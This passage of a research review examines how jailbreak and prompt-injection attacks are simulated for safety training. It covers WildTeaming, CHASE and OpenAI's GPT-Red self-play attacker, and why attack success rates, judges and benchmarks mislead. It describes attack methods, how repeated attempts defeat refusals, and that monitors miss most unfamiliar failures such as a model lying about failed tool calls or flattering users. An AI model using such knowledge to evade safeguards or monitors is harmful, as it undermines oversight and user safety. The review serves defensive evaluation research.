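Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the pattern by citing an earlier finding that 98% of jailbreaks collected online involve some kind of pretence. But the harm to users from refusing such requests depends on how many of them are attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, including 1,000 attacks, and that 98% of the attacks and 2% of the other requests involve fiction. Then 980 of the fictional requests are attacks and 19,980 are harmless, so fewer than 5% are attacks. A defender that refuses fiction would block about 20 harmless requests from novelists, players and students for every attack.

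### Real tactics and synthetic goals

*WildTeaming at Scale* tried to widen the range of attacks in training data by taking tactics from real users. The researchers collected 16,854 prompts from two sets of chatbot conversations. A moderation tool had flagged each conversation, and each prompt had drawn a harmful answer from a weakly protected model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts, then had GPT-4 look for these and other tactics in the whole collection. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. The number of clusters depends on how finely GPT-4 described the tactics. The collection also leaves out any attack the moderation tool missed.

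Only the tactics came from users; GPT-4 wrote the harmful requests, and models disguised each one with two to seven tactics chosen at random. Like the equal weights that Quaye and colleagues gave their strategies, random choice doesn't reflect how often people use each tactic. It also doesn't reflect which tactics they combine. The dataset has 262,000 examples in four groups, covering direct and disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests.

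The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different combinations of these groups. The first three columns of results show attack success rates.

| Safety examples in training | Direct requests (HarmBench) | Disguised requests, same pipeline | Jailbreaks from another collection | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
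| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

A developer who assumed that attackers ask bluntly would have trained the model only on direct requests, and it would still have failed on more than half of the disguised ones. Training only on harmful requests made the model refuse most harmless prompts that looked like attacks. This problem barely showed up on XSTest, where refusals rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%.

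The model trained on harmful requests had the lowest failure rate on attacks from its own pipeline (0.2%), but it failed on 36.7% of jailbreaks from elsewhere, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on the full mixture. A developer who tested only on the pipeline's own attacks would have wrongly chosen the harmful requests over the full mixture as training data.

### What a held-out test can support

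None of the attacks in that table were in the training set, but they tested different things. A claim that a defence generalizes depends on what was new to the model.

| What is new | What usually stays the same | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Strategies, settings, attacker's powers | The model has not merely memorized prompts |
| Attack family | Settings, attacker's powers | It can resist unfamiliar strategies |
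| Setting | Attacker's powers, often the strategies | Its resistance carries over to other tasks, tools or formats |
| Threat model | Perhaps only a general idea of harm | It can resist attackers with other aims, access or resources |

*HaloGuard 1.0* keeps related examples together when it splits its data, so that near-copies don't appear in both the training and test sets. This is good practice, but any gaps in the rules are also in the test set. Cunningham and colleagues went further by testing on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. One person's attacks tend to resemble one another, so splitting the data by person makes a stricter test than splitting it by prompt, and may also bring in new strategies.

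Sharma and colleagues built a set of 5,681 attacks from tactics and text changes that their training pipeline had not used. The model and its filters together blocked more than 95% of these attacks, whereas the model alone blocked 14%. This is good evidence that the filters help against unfamiliar tactics, but every attack was an attempt to get an answer to one of the same ten chemical-weapons questions.

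*CHASE* compares training sources more directly. Its attacker learned by reinforcement learning without seeing any jailbreak examples. Markasserithodi and colleagues used the same procedure to train one defender on this attacker's output and another on attacks from PAIR. They tested both defenders against five attack methods, scoring refusals 0 and harmful answers closer to 1 the more specific and convincing they were. The average score fell by 43.2% for the first defender and 28.6% for the second. The gap on unfamiliar methods must be wider than the gap between these averages, because PAIR was one of the five methods and the second defender did well on it.

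This experiment shows that the source of the attacks can matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The first attacker had practised on the same model that later trained on its attacks, which may have made them more useful. The five methods may also share strategies. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the result to their attacker discovering framings that recur across other methods, so some of the "unseen" attacks may have been reworded versions of familiar types. They used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

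In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that training a model on successful attacks did not carry over reliably from text to code. *UniGuard* (2026) removed different formats from a filter's training data to test how much each mattered. Removing ordinary prompts, answers or conversations made little difference, perhaps because the underlying model had already learned from similar data. Removing records of agents at work lowered the score from 66.4 to 62.4 on one agent benchmark and from 64.8 to 60.5 on another. These modest losses suggest that more chat data would not fully replace examples of agents.

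Developers of commercial filters rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to find a threat that a filter wasn't trained on. For *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own filters on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. One was jailbreaks, and the others were misbehaviour by the model itself, such as lying about a failed tool call or extreme flattery. They used a model to check that the excluded kinds were almost absent from the training set.

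The filters caught an average of 39% of the unfamiliar failures at a threshold that rarely flagged familiar safe conversations. Adding detectors that flag anything unlike the training data raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than using a filter 20 times as large. These detectors don't need examples of a new threat, but they can also flag harmless conversations that are unfamiliar, so Feng and colleagues included safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure how often this happens. Even the combined system missed more than half of the failures, so a filter's success on familiar threats is weak evidence that it will catch a different kind.

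### GPT-Red and its threat model

The largest published case of safety training on simulated attacks is OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker mainly learned prompt injection, through material an agent reads and through chat messages that try to override a developer's instructions. It also had some training in jailbreaks.

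GPT-Red learned through joint training, which OpenAI calls self-play. For prompt injection against agents, each round works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attacker may write and gives it a goal, such as stealing simulated private data.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits a final attack.
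4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn no reward.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the original task. Both models then learn from the result.

Under the stated threat model, the attacker can change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It typically sees only the user's latest message and the text it will replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times.

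After a query, GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. An outsider attacking a commercial product would seldom see this, so GPT-Red is stronger in this respect than most real attackers. But it has less access than someone who controls several web pages or has already altered an agent's standing instructions. *AutoRedClaw*, by contrast, tests attacks on the instructions and memories that an agent reloads.

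The checks add further assumptions. Some attacks must match the format a tool normally returns or stay within a length limit. When the attacker replaces an image the agent needs, the new image must preserve the facts required for the user's task. This keeps the task solvable but excludes an attacker whose goal is to give the user false figures.

OpenAI rejects simulated jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. It also rejects those that don't look like plausible user conversations. Without this second rule, the simulated attacker might learn to exploit quirks that no user would find. But real attackers can use implausible text, and some existing automated methods produce text that reads as gibberish. The filtered attacks give the defender no practice against such text.

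### What GPT-Red's results show

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies, as the attackers did in Bullwinkel and colleagues' work and in Tava's. OpenAI then trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. However, a low transfer rate doesn't show how many different strategies the attacker used.

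Self-play doesn't always seem to reduce the diversity of attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that its trained attackers wrote more varied attacks than the untrained model. But the paper measured variety with embeddings, which also reflect an attack's subject.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human competitors on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, and GPT-Red found working attacks in more of them. Wallace and colleagues warn that this result doesn't make GPT-Red better in general, since people may "find novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red." The comparison could not measure people's ability to invent new scenarios, because the competition had fixed the scenarios in advance.

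The company then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model. It measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work on software. On these held-out attacks and settings, GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% and reached 89% in the best case.

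Splitting the attacks by strength is a stricter test than splitting them randomly, because the model can't pass by resisting only easy attacks. But the same attacker produced both halves, so they may share attack families. The agentic coding test is better evidence of generalization to a new setting, because GPT-5.6 had no adversarial training in that setting. It resisted more than half of the attacks. Many still succeeded, although OpenAI notes that grading errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from scoring 100% on some of these tests.

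In an internal copy of the competition, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to each model it faced, and it succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a low average can still leave a persistent attacker with a good chance of success. However, the test left out the additional protections around OpenAI's products, so GPT-Red may have had an easier task than a real attacker would.

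A more important limitation is that GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks. GPT-5.6 may have become especially good at resisting the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to write, and the test leaves out any strategies that GPT-Red misses. Attacks written by people provide a partial check. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the original human attacks from the competition. The grader had marked one as successful, but the researchers inspected it and found that the grader was wrong. However, people had written these attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not revise them when they failed, so a new competition against GPT-5.6 would have been a harder test.

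These results are evidence that the safety training generalizes to new wording and, to some extent, to new settings. The human attacks may have included new families of attack, but OpenAI doesn't separate them by strategy. There is much less evidence about new threat models, such as an attacker who controls several sources at once. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red was trained less on images, attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks. A developer worried about someone splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests would need to test for that separately, even if the model resists prompt injection well.

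## Attack success rates, judges and benchmarks near their ceiling

The evidence that safety training works is usually an attack success rate. That rate depends on the attacks, the judge and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### What a judge assumes

The designer of a judge must decide what counts as harm, how much useful detail an answer must contain, and what minimum score counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three judges that make these choices differently. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench.

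The simplest judge, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. In effect, it treats everything except a refusal as harmful. The second is a classifier that learned from pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT. In their published form, these give

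score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer rated 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5 and fails, but one more point on either scale would make it a success.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
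| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read the 50 answers from one model, Vicuna, that the classifier had scored, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were useless translations.

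The Qwen3 judge was not always the strictest, as the fictional stories show, and without independent labels nobody can tell which judge was right about those stories. Some of the disagreement comes from the set-up, because some attacks produced several answers to a request, and the judges did not all score the same one. Qwen3-30B had also written the persuasion attacks, which it then rated as the most successful. But *ShallowDefend* (2026), which describes a defence for longer conversations, reports a similar problem. Its judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated, and the judges disagreed on a substantial fraction of individual answers.

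### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels. The labellers rated how far each answer complied with a harmful request and counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. Golchin and Wetter's judge required an answer to work in the real world, so a willing but useless answer would count as harmful under the labellers' standard but not under the judge's.

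On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. This result needs some care, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy on all answers would be much higher. For a success rate, however, the flagged answers are the ones that matter, and people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

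Adding more judges may not help much. If their mistakes were independent, a judge would be right about as often as usual on answers the others got wrong. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time when all the others had failed. On some harmful goals, the judges almost all agreed and were consistently wrong.

### When two success rates can be compared

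Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical researcher, for example, would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to estimate its quantity accurately, which depends on both the prompts and the judge.

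The prompts can fail this condition by being harmless. In one large comparison of jailbreaks, models answered between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts without any jailbreak. Some asked about things like how adult websites sell subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts about political activities and found that answering only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

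The effect of the judge's mistakes follows from a short formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then, on average:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successful for the first model, the reported success rate will be 60%. If it labels 76% and 16% as successful for the second, the reported rate will be 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Something like this happened with Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of answering safely that two judges often mistook for harm.

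False positives matter most when failures are rare. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, a model that truly fails on 1% of attacks has a reported rate of 5.9%, and a model that fails twice as often has a rate of 6.7%. A developer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A judge's error rates have to be measured against human labels on the same model's answers to the same kind of attack, and jailbreak studies rarely report them.

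### The number of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues also criticize a study in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method drew 392 answers for each harmful goal and kept the most promising, while the second drew one. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A 2% chance per try becomes 87% in 100 tries. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance becomes 98%.

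Tries are rarely independent, partly because some goals are harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of tries on average. If every goal has the same 2% chance, the attacker will reach 87% of the goals within 100 tries. If half the goals have a 4% chance and the rest have none, the attacker will reach 49%. If 2% of the goals always succeed and the others never do, the attacker will reach only 2%, no matter how many tries they make. A test with one try per goal can't distinguish these cases.

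One attempt can also affect the next. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better over time, while small variations on a bad idea will tend to fail together. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore treat a curve of success against attempts as a description of the model combined with one attack generator and one judge. They recommend choosing the number of attempts before the test, so that nobody can pick a flattering point on the curve afterwards.

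The choice of k, like PAIR's limit of 20 queries, is an assumption about how long the attacker will keep trying. With k = 1, the attacker gives up after one refusal. One published method allows 10,000 prompts per goal, which implies an attacker with a program, a budget and an account that nobody blocks. Either assumption could be realistic for some threat, but results obtained under one aren't comparable with results obtained under the other.

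Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers unusually random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical, but it suggests that repetition explains much of the apparent success of some sophisticated attacks.

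Nguyen and colleagues repeated each plain request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. With one try each, none of the 50 requests had succeeded against Llama 2 according to any of the three judges. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One researcher read the answers and informally estimated 42%. If every request had the same chance of success, a 50% success rate in 100 tries would correspond to about 0.7% per try. At that rate, a test that tried each of the 50 requests once would find no successful requests about 71% of the time.

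More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one answer to 99% of goals in 100 tries, even if the model never helps. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, on one small model, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before a correction for false positives and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

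The budget can also change which attack looks best. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat the fictional story by 64% to 32%, but it was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the story only one. When each got up to five, the story won by 66% to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

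### Benchmarks near their ceiling

Ulurmak and Kurban reject any fixed score as a threshold for saturation, because whether a benchmark still distinguishes between the models of interest depends on which models are compared, how they are tested and how uncertain their scores are.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 widely used benchmarks. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains, their index is exp(−R²), where R is a normalized measure based on the top five models' scores. The index approaches 1 as those scores converge. Of these benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often than newer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

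The 2026 scores on XSTest and HarmBench show why the choice of models matters. On XSTest, Jordan found refusal rates from 0.4% to 2.8% across six models. That is the difference between one refusal and seven, which could easily be chance when comparing the highest and lowest of six scores, so XSTest hardly separates these models. HarmBench's original requests can still identify a weakly guarded model, as the gap between GPT-4o (0.5%) and Grok 4 (36%) showed, even though scores on them poorly predicted resistance to rewritten requests.

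A near-perfect score has several possible explanations, and each predicts something different about a follow-up test.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model is robust | Failures stay rare with new wording, new attack families, more attempts and stronger attackers |
| The model recognizes familiar wording | It refuses new prompts in the old style, but answers the same requests in different words |
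| Test items leaked into its training data | Failures rise on new prompts that match the old ones in style and difficulty |
| The threat model is easy | Rewording makes little difference, but failures rise when the attacker gets more attempts, messages or tools |
| The judge misses failures | People find harmful answers among those the judge marked safe |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, GPT-5.6's full score on the human attacks from the prompt-injection competition may reflect both real robustness and a threat model that was easy because the attackers could not respond to its defences.

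Researchers at Scale AI checked for leaked items in mathematics by writing GSM1K, a new set of school math problems designed to match GSM8K. Some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while some from the Phi and Mistral families did noticeably worse on the new one. A developer could write new safety prompts in the same way, although it is harder to match requests for harmfulness than math problems for difficulty. Outsiders can rarely search the training data directly, and a search for exact copies can miss paraphrases.

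### What safety benchmarks measure

Even a benchmark that separates models well may not measure what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They used two ideas from the social sciences: convergent validity, which means that tests of the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different things should agree less closely.

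Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, four of them because of saturation. Among the rest, capability tests of the same concept agreed fairly consistently, but safety tests often did not. Many pairs of tests for refusal, for bias or for detecting unsafe text had near-zero or negative correlations. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that scores well on one refusal benchmark would do well on another.

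Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. In a statistical model that included both, the effect of a shared format was twice as large (0.275 versus 0.138). When the researchers grouped formats only by whether a language model was the judge, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater agreement. Replacing the judge on four benchmarks barely changed these results, so they don't depend on that particular judge model.

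Some tests seem to measure something other than what they are meant to. BBQ, a bias benchmark, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it was the only bias benchmark Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, has a similar ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so the score doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or withholds it.

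Low agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, refusing to insult someone and refusing to explain a weapon may be different abilities. Bunched scores also make rankings noisy, which weakens correlations, and the researchers removed only the most saturated benchmarks. But the main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so older models alone don't explain them.

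### Why old assumptions persist

Researchers may choose a benchmark for reasons other than the quality of its threat model. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) with 382 other papers on the same topics, all from between November 2022 and November 2024. A benchmark's citations per day had a correlation of 0.71 with the prominence of its best-known author, measured by how often other researchers cite that person's work.

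Benchmarks whose code ran had more citations than those with no accessible code. Measures of code quality, such as maintainability, did not correlate significantly with citations. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes. The others needed repairs or had no usable code, and two teams that repair the same benchmark differently may report results that aren't comparable.

These are correlations, and well-known researchers may produce better benchmarks. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, and the study found no significant difference between code that ran and code that didn't. Chu and colleagues also assessed the software, not the realism of the attacks. Still, if researchers choose tests for being well known and easy to run, neither reason will lead them to drop a test whose threat assumptions are outdated.

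New datasets also reuse old prompts. *SafetyFlow* reports that about 30% of the prompts in each of four safety benchmarks were redundant. Its own benchmark draws on a pool of two million texts, 47.6% of them from existing datasets, and takes its categories from three earlier benchmarks. The pipeline removed near-duplicates and any prompt that failed against every model in a random set. This makes the new benchmark harder, but a threat missing from all the older datasets could enter only through the pool's web texts or model-written prompts, and it would still have to fit one of the inherited categories.

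AdvBench was published in 2023, and researchers were still using its attack goals in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 requests from a subset that the creators of the PAIR attack had selected in 2023 to avoid duplicates. The age of the requests mattered little because they were comparing judges and attempt budgets. It would matter much more if a developer cited a low success rate on the same requests as evidence that a new model is safe.

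## Writing the threat assumptions down

A reader who sees only a success rate on a set of old requests can't tell which attackers those requests are supposed to represent. Researchers had the same problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, such as an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it.

### What researchers on adversarial examples asked for

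By 2018, dozens of papers had proposed defences against an attacker who is allowed to make only small changes to an image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that faced this kind of attacker and found no compelling case. A common example was a stop sign altered slightly to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead, without any knowledge of machine learning.

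Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state the rules of the game: what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. They also asked anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic example that fits it. The choice of rules could determine the result. One defence for a classifier of handwritten digits had survived many attacks under the usual rules, but it failed every time when Gilmer and colleagues ignored those rules and changed the image's background, leaving the digit readable.

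Their paper also contains an example of an assumption expressed as a number. Defences often make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let c be the accuracy that a defence loses on ordinary inputs, g the accuracy it gains under attack, and a the share of inputs that come from attackers. The defence improves overall accuracy if

a × g > (1 − a) × c, which means a > c / (c + g)

One published defence gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost otherwise, so its threshold was 7.1%. A company could check whether attackers send at least that share of its inputs, whereas the claim that attackers are a serious threat can't be checked. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that attackers use the method in the test.

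Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, asked for a threat model that covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argued, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible to disprove or trivially easy to disprove with an attacker who has unlimited powers. The threat model also restricts critics, because beating a defence with powers it was never meant to resist is informative but doesn't refute the original claim. They also wanted researchers to test each defence against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it.

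Many academic attacks use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared academic research on attacks with practice. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

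They then reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Attack papers usually measured the attacker's effort in queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues asked for threat models that describe the whole system instead of the model alone, and that include the human effort an attack takes.

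Their title is stronger than their evidence, because a news report about an incident would rarely reveal how the attacker designed an input. They concede in their slides that they can't yet prove the title's claim. But the gap between research and practice has persisted. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS: Is Less More?* (2026) cites work by Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

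### A record for a synthetic dataset

A record for synthetic data has to cover the seeds, instructions, filters and judge as well as the attacker, because they also contain assumptions. The table below is a record for a hypothetical dataset that uses 400 simulated conversations to test whether a chatbot helps with romance fraud.

| Item | Choice | Evidence for it | What would show it to be wrong |
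|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get money from people met online | Published scam cases | Cases in which fraudsters mainly want something else, such as identity documents |
| Skill | Writes well, can't program | Guess | Cases involving custom software |
| Knowledge | Knows that the chatbot refuses open requests | Guess | Fraudsters sharing details of its safeguards |
| Access | One account, text only, no other model | Simplest to test | Banned users who combined several accounts or models |
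| Budget and attempts | $20 a month, five conversations per goal | The developer's own test budget | More than 10% of fraudsters making over five attempts |
| Harms included | Romance fraud, fake investments | Published scam cases | Experts judging that some prompts involve no fraud |
| Harms excluded | Bogus police scams, cloned voices | Lack of time; the chatbot has no voice | Police scams turning up in misuse reports, or the chatbot gaining a voice |
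| Languages | English, Spanish | The chatbot's two main languages | Complaints from victims who speak other languages |
| Seeds | 20 goals that two employees took from news stories | News archive | A fraud investigator naming common goals that are missing |
| Instructions | Published in full; they ask for indirect requests | A small trial | Different instructions producing many more failures |
| Attacker model | Name, version and date | Availability | A second model finding failures that this one missed |
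| Filters | Removed near-duplicates and unclear conversations, keeping 400 of 1,000 | None | A different failure rate on a sample of the removed conversations |
| Judge and cut-off | Name and version; 7 out of 10 counts as a success | Agreed with people on 90 of 100 answers | People finding useful help in answers that scored below 7 |

Some of these choices are guesses, and others depend on time or money. This is normal, and readers who know it can decide which rows to distrust. Developers can add detail to the rows that matter most, for example with Feffer and colleagues' thirteen dimensions for describing the instructions. OpenAI's description of GPT-Red already specifies access and query limits quite precisely.

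The last column is the hardest to fill in well, because the test has to be one that the assumption could fail. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 recorded incidents into nine threat categories and reports that every incident fit. But 61% of them went into one category, misuse. Categories this broad could fit almost any incident, so the result is weak evidence that the list is complete.

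The row on attempts is easier to test. Suppose the company reviews 50 accounts that it banned for romance fraud and finds that 20 made more than five attempts at the same goal. If the true share were 10%, the company would expect to find about 5, and finding 20 would be extremely unlikely. Banned accounts may be unusually persistent, since every attempt is another chance of being caught, so 40% would be a poor estimate for all fraudsters. The finding would still be a good reason to repeat the test with more attempts.

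### What existing forms leave out

Gebru and colleagues proposed a widely known form in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. A team could describe its seeds under collection and its filters under cleaning, but none of the groups is about attackers. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that the form covers some security matters but deals with maintenance only in general terms. Both the datasheet and a later form, *Data Cards* (2022), include a question about unsuitable uses, where a developer could warn readers not to treat a test's failure rate as the rate in deployment.

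Risk cards, which Derczynski and colleagues proposed in 2023, are closer to a threat model. Each card describes one risk from a language model, including who could be harmed, the kind of harm and how it might happen, with sample prompts and answers. The cards are useful for the rows on harms, but they document risks rather than datasets, so they don't show how many attempts the simulated attacker made or what the filters removed.

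Some developers publish their red-teaming instructions, as *SSP-Bench* does. These instructions show what kind of attacker the model was supposed to imitate, but not whether it did so or which of its attacks remained after filtering.

### Finding assumptions that nobody noticed

People can only fill in a form with assumptions they know they are making. Intelligence analysts look for the others with a technique called the key assumptions check. In the version described in the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts write down their conclusion and list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They challenge each premise, then keep the ones the conclusion depends on and note what information would undermine them. One of the primer's examples is the 2002 search for the Washington sniper, when many people expected a lone gunman in a white van, but the killers were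 two people in a blue car.

In the invented example, the conclusion might be that the chatbot rarely helps with romance fraud. That holds only if, among other things, the person using the chatbot is the fraudster. An outsider might ask about a victim who wants help applying for a loan to rescue a fiancé she has never met. None of the 400 conversations includes such a victim, and the authors could have filled in every row of the table without thinking of one.

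People who wrote the seeds together probably share blind spots, so at least one participant should come from outside the team, ideally someone who has worked with fraud victims. Little published evidence shows how much the technique improves analysts' judgements, but it is easy to try.

### Estimating the number of attacks and the damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on assumptions about attackers. They modelled nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and estimated four factors for each:

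expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They published their detailed reasoning for one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment. The table shows how they estimated the number of groups that attack small and medium-sized companies in a particular way.

| Assumption | Number left |
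|---|---|
| Criminals or groups who use ransomware supplied by others | 700 |
| About a third are organized groups of roughly ten people | 200 |
| 40% of those groups attack companies of this size | 80 |
| 40% of those both lock files and threaten to publish stolen data | 32 |
| 29% of those get in by the chosen route | about 10 |

The estimated number of groups ranges from 1 to 40. There were three estimates of yearly attempts per group: 150 from the likely workload, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from how often a group would need a success to stay motivated. The final estimate is 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

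A critic can now dispute one step at a time. For example, the 40% in the fourth row comes from a single source, which Murray and colleagues chose because its figure was the easiest to use. Other sources they list found stolen data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although theft doesn't always accompany locked files. Replacing 40% with 90% would raise the final number from about 10 groups to 21 and double the expected damage.

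Similar estimates could provide the weights for a dataset's failure rate. For each attack type t, multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker gives the number of attacks, and therefore p(t). The damage per successful attack could serve as the severity w(t).

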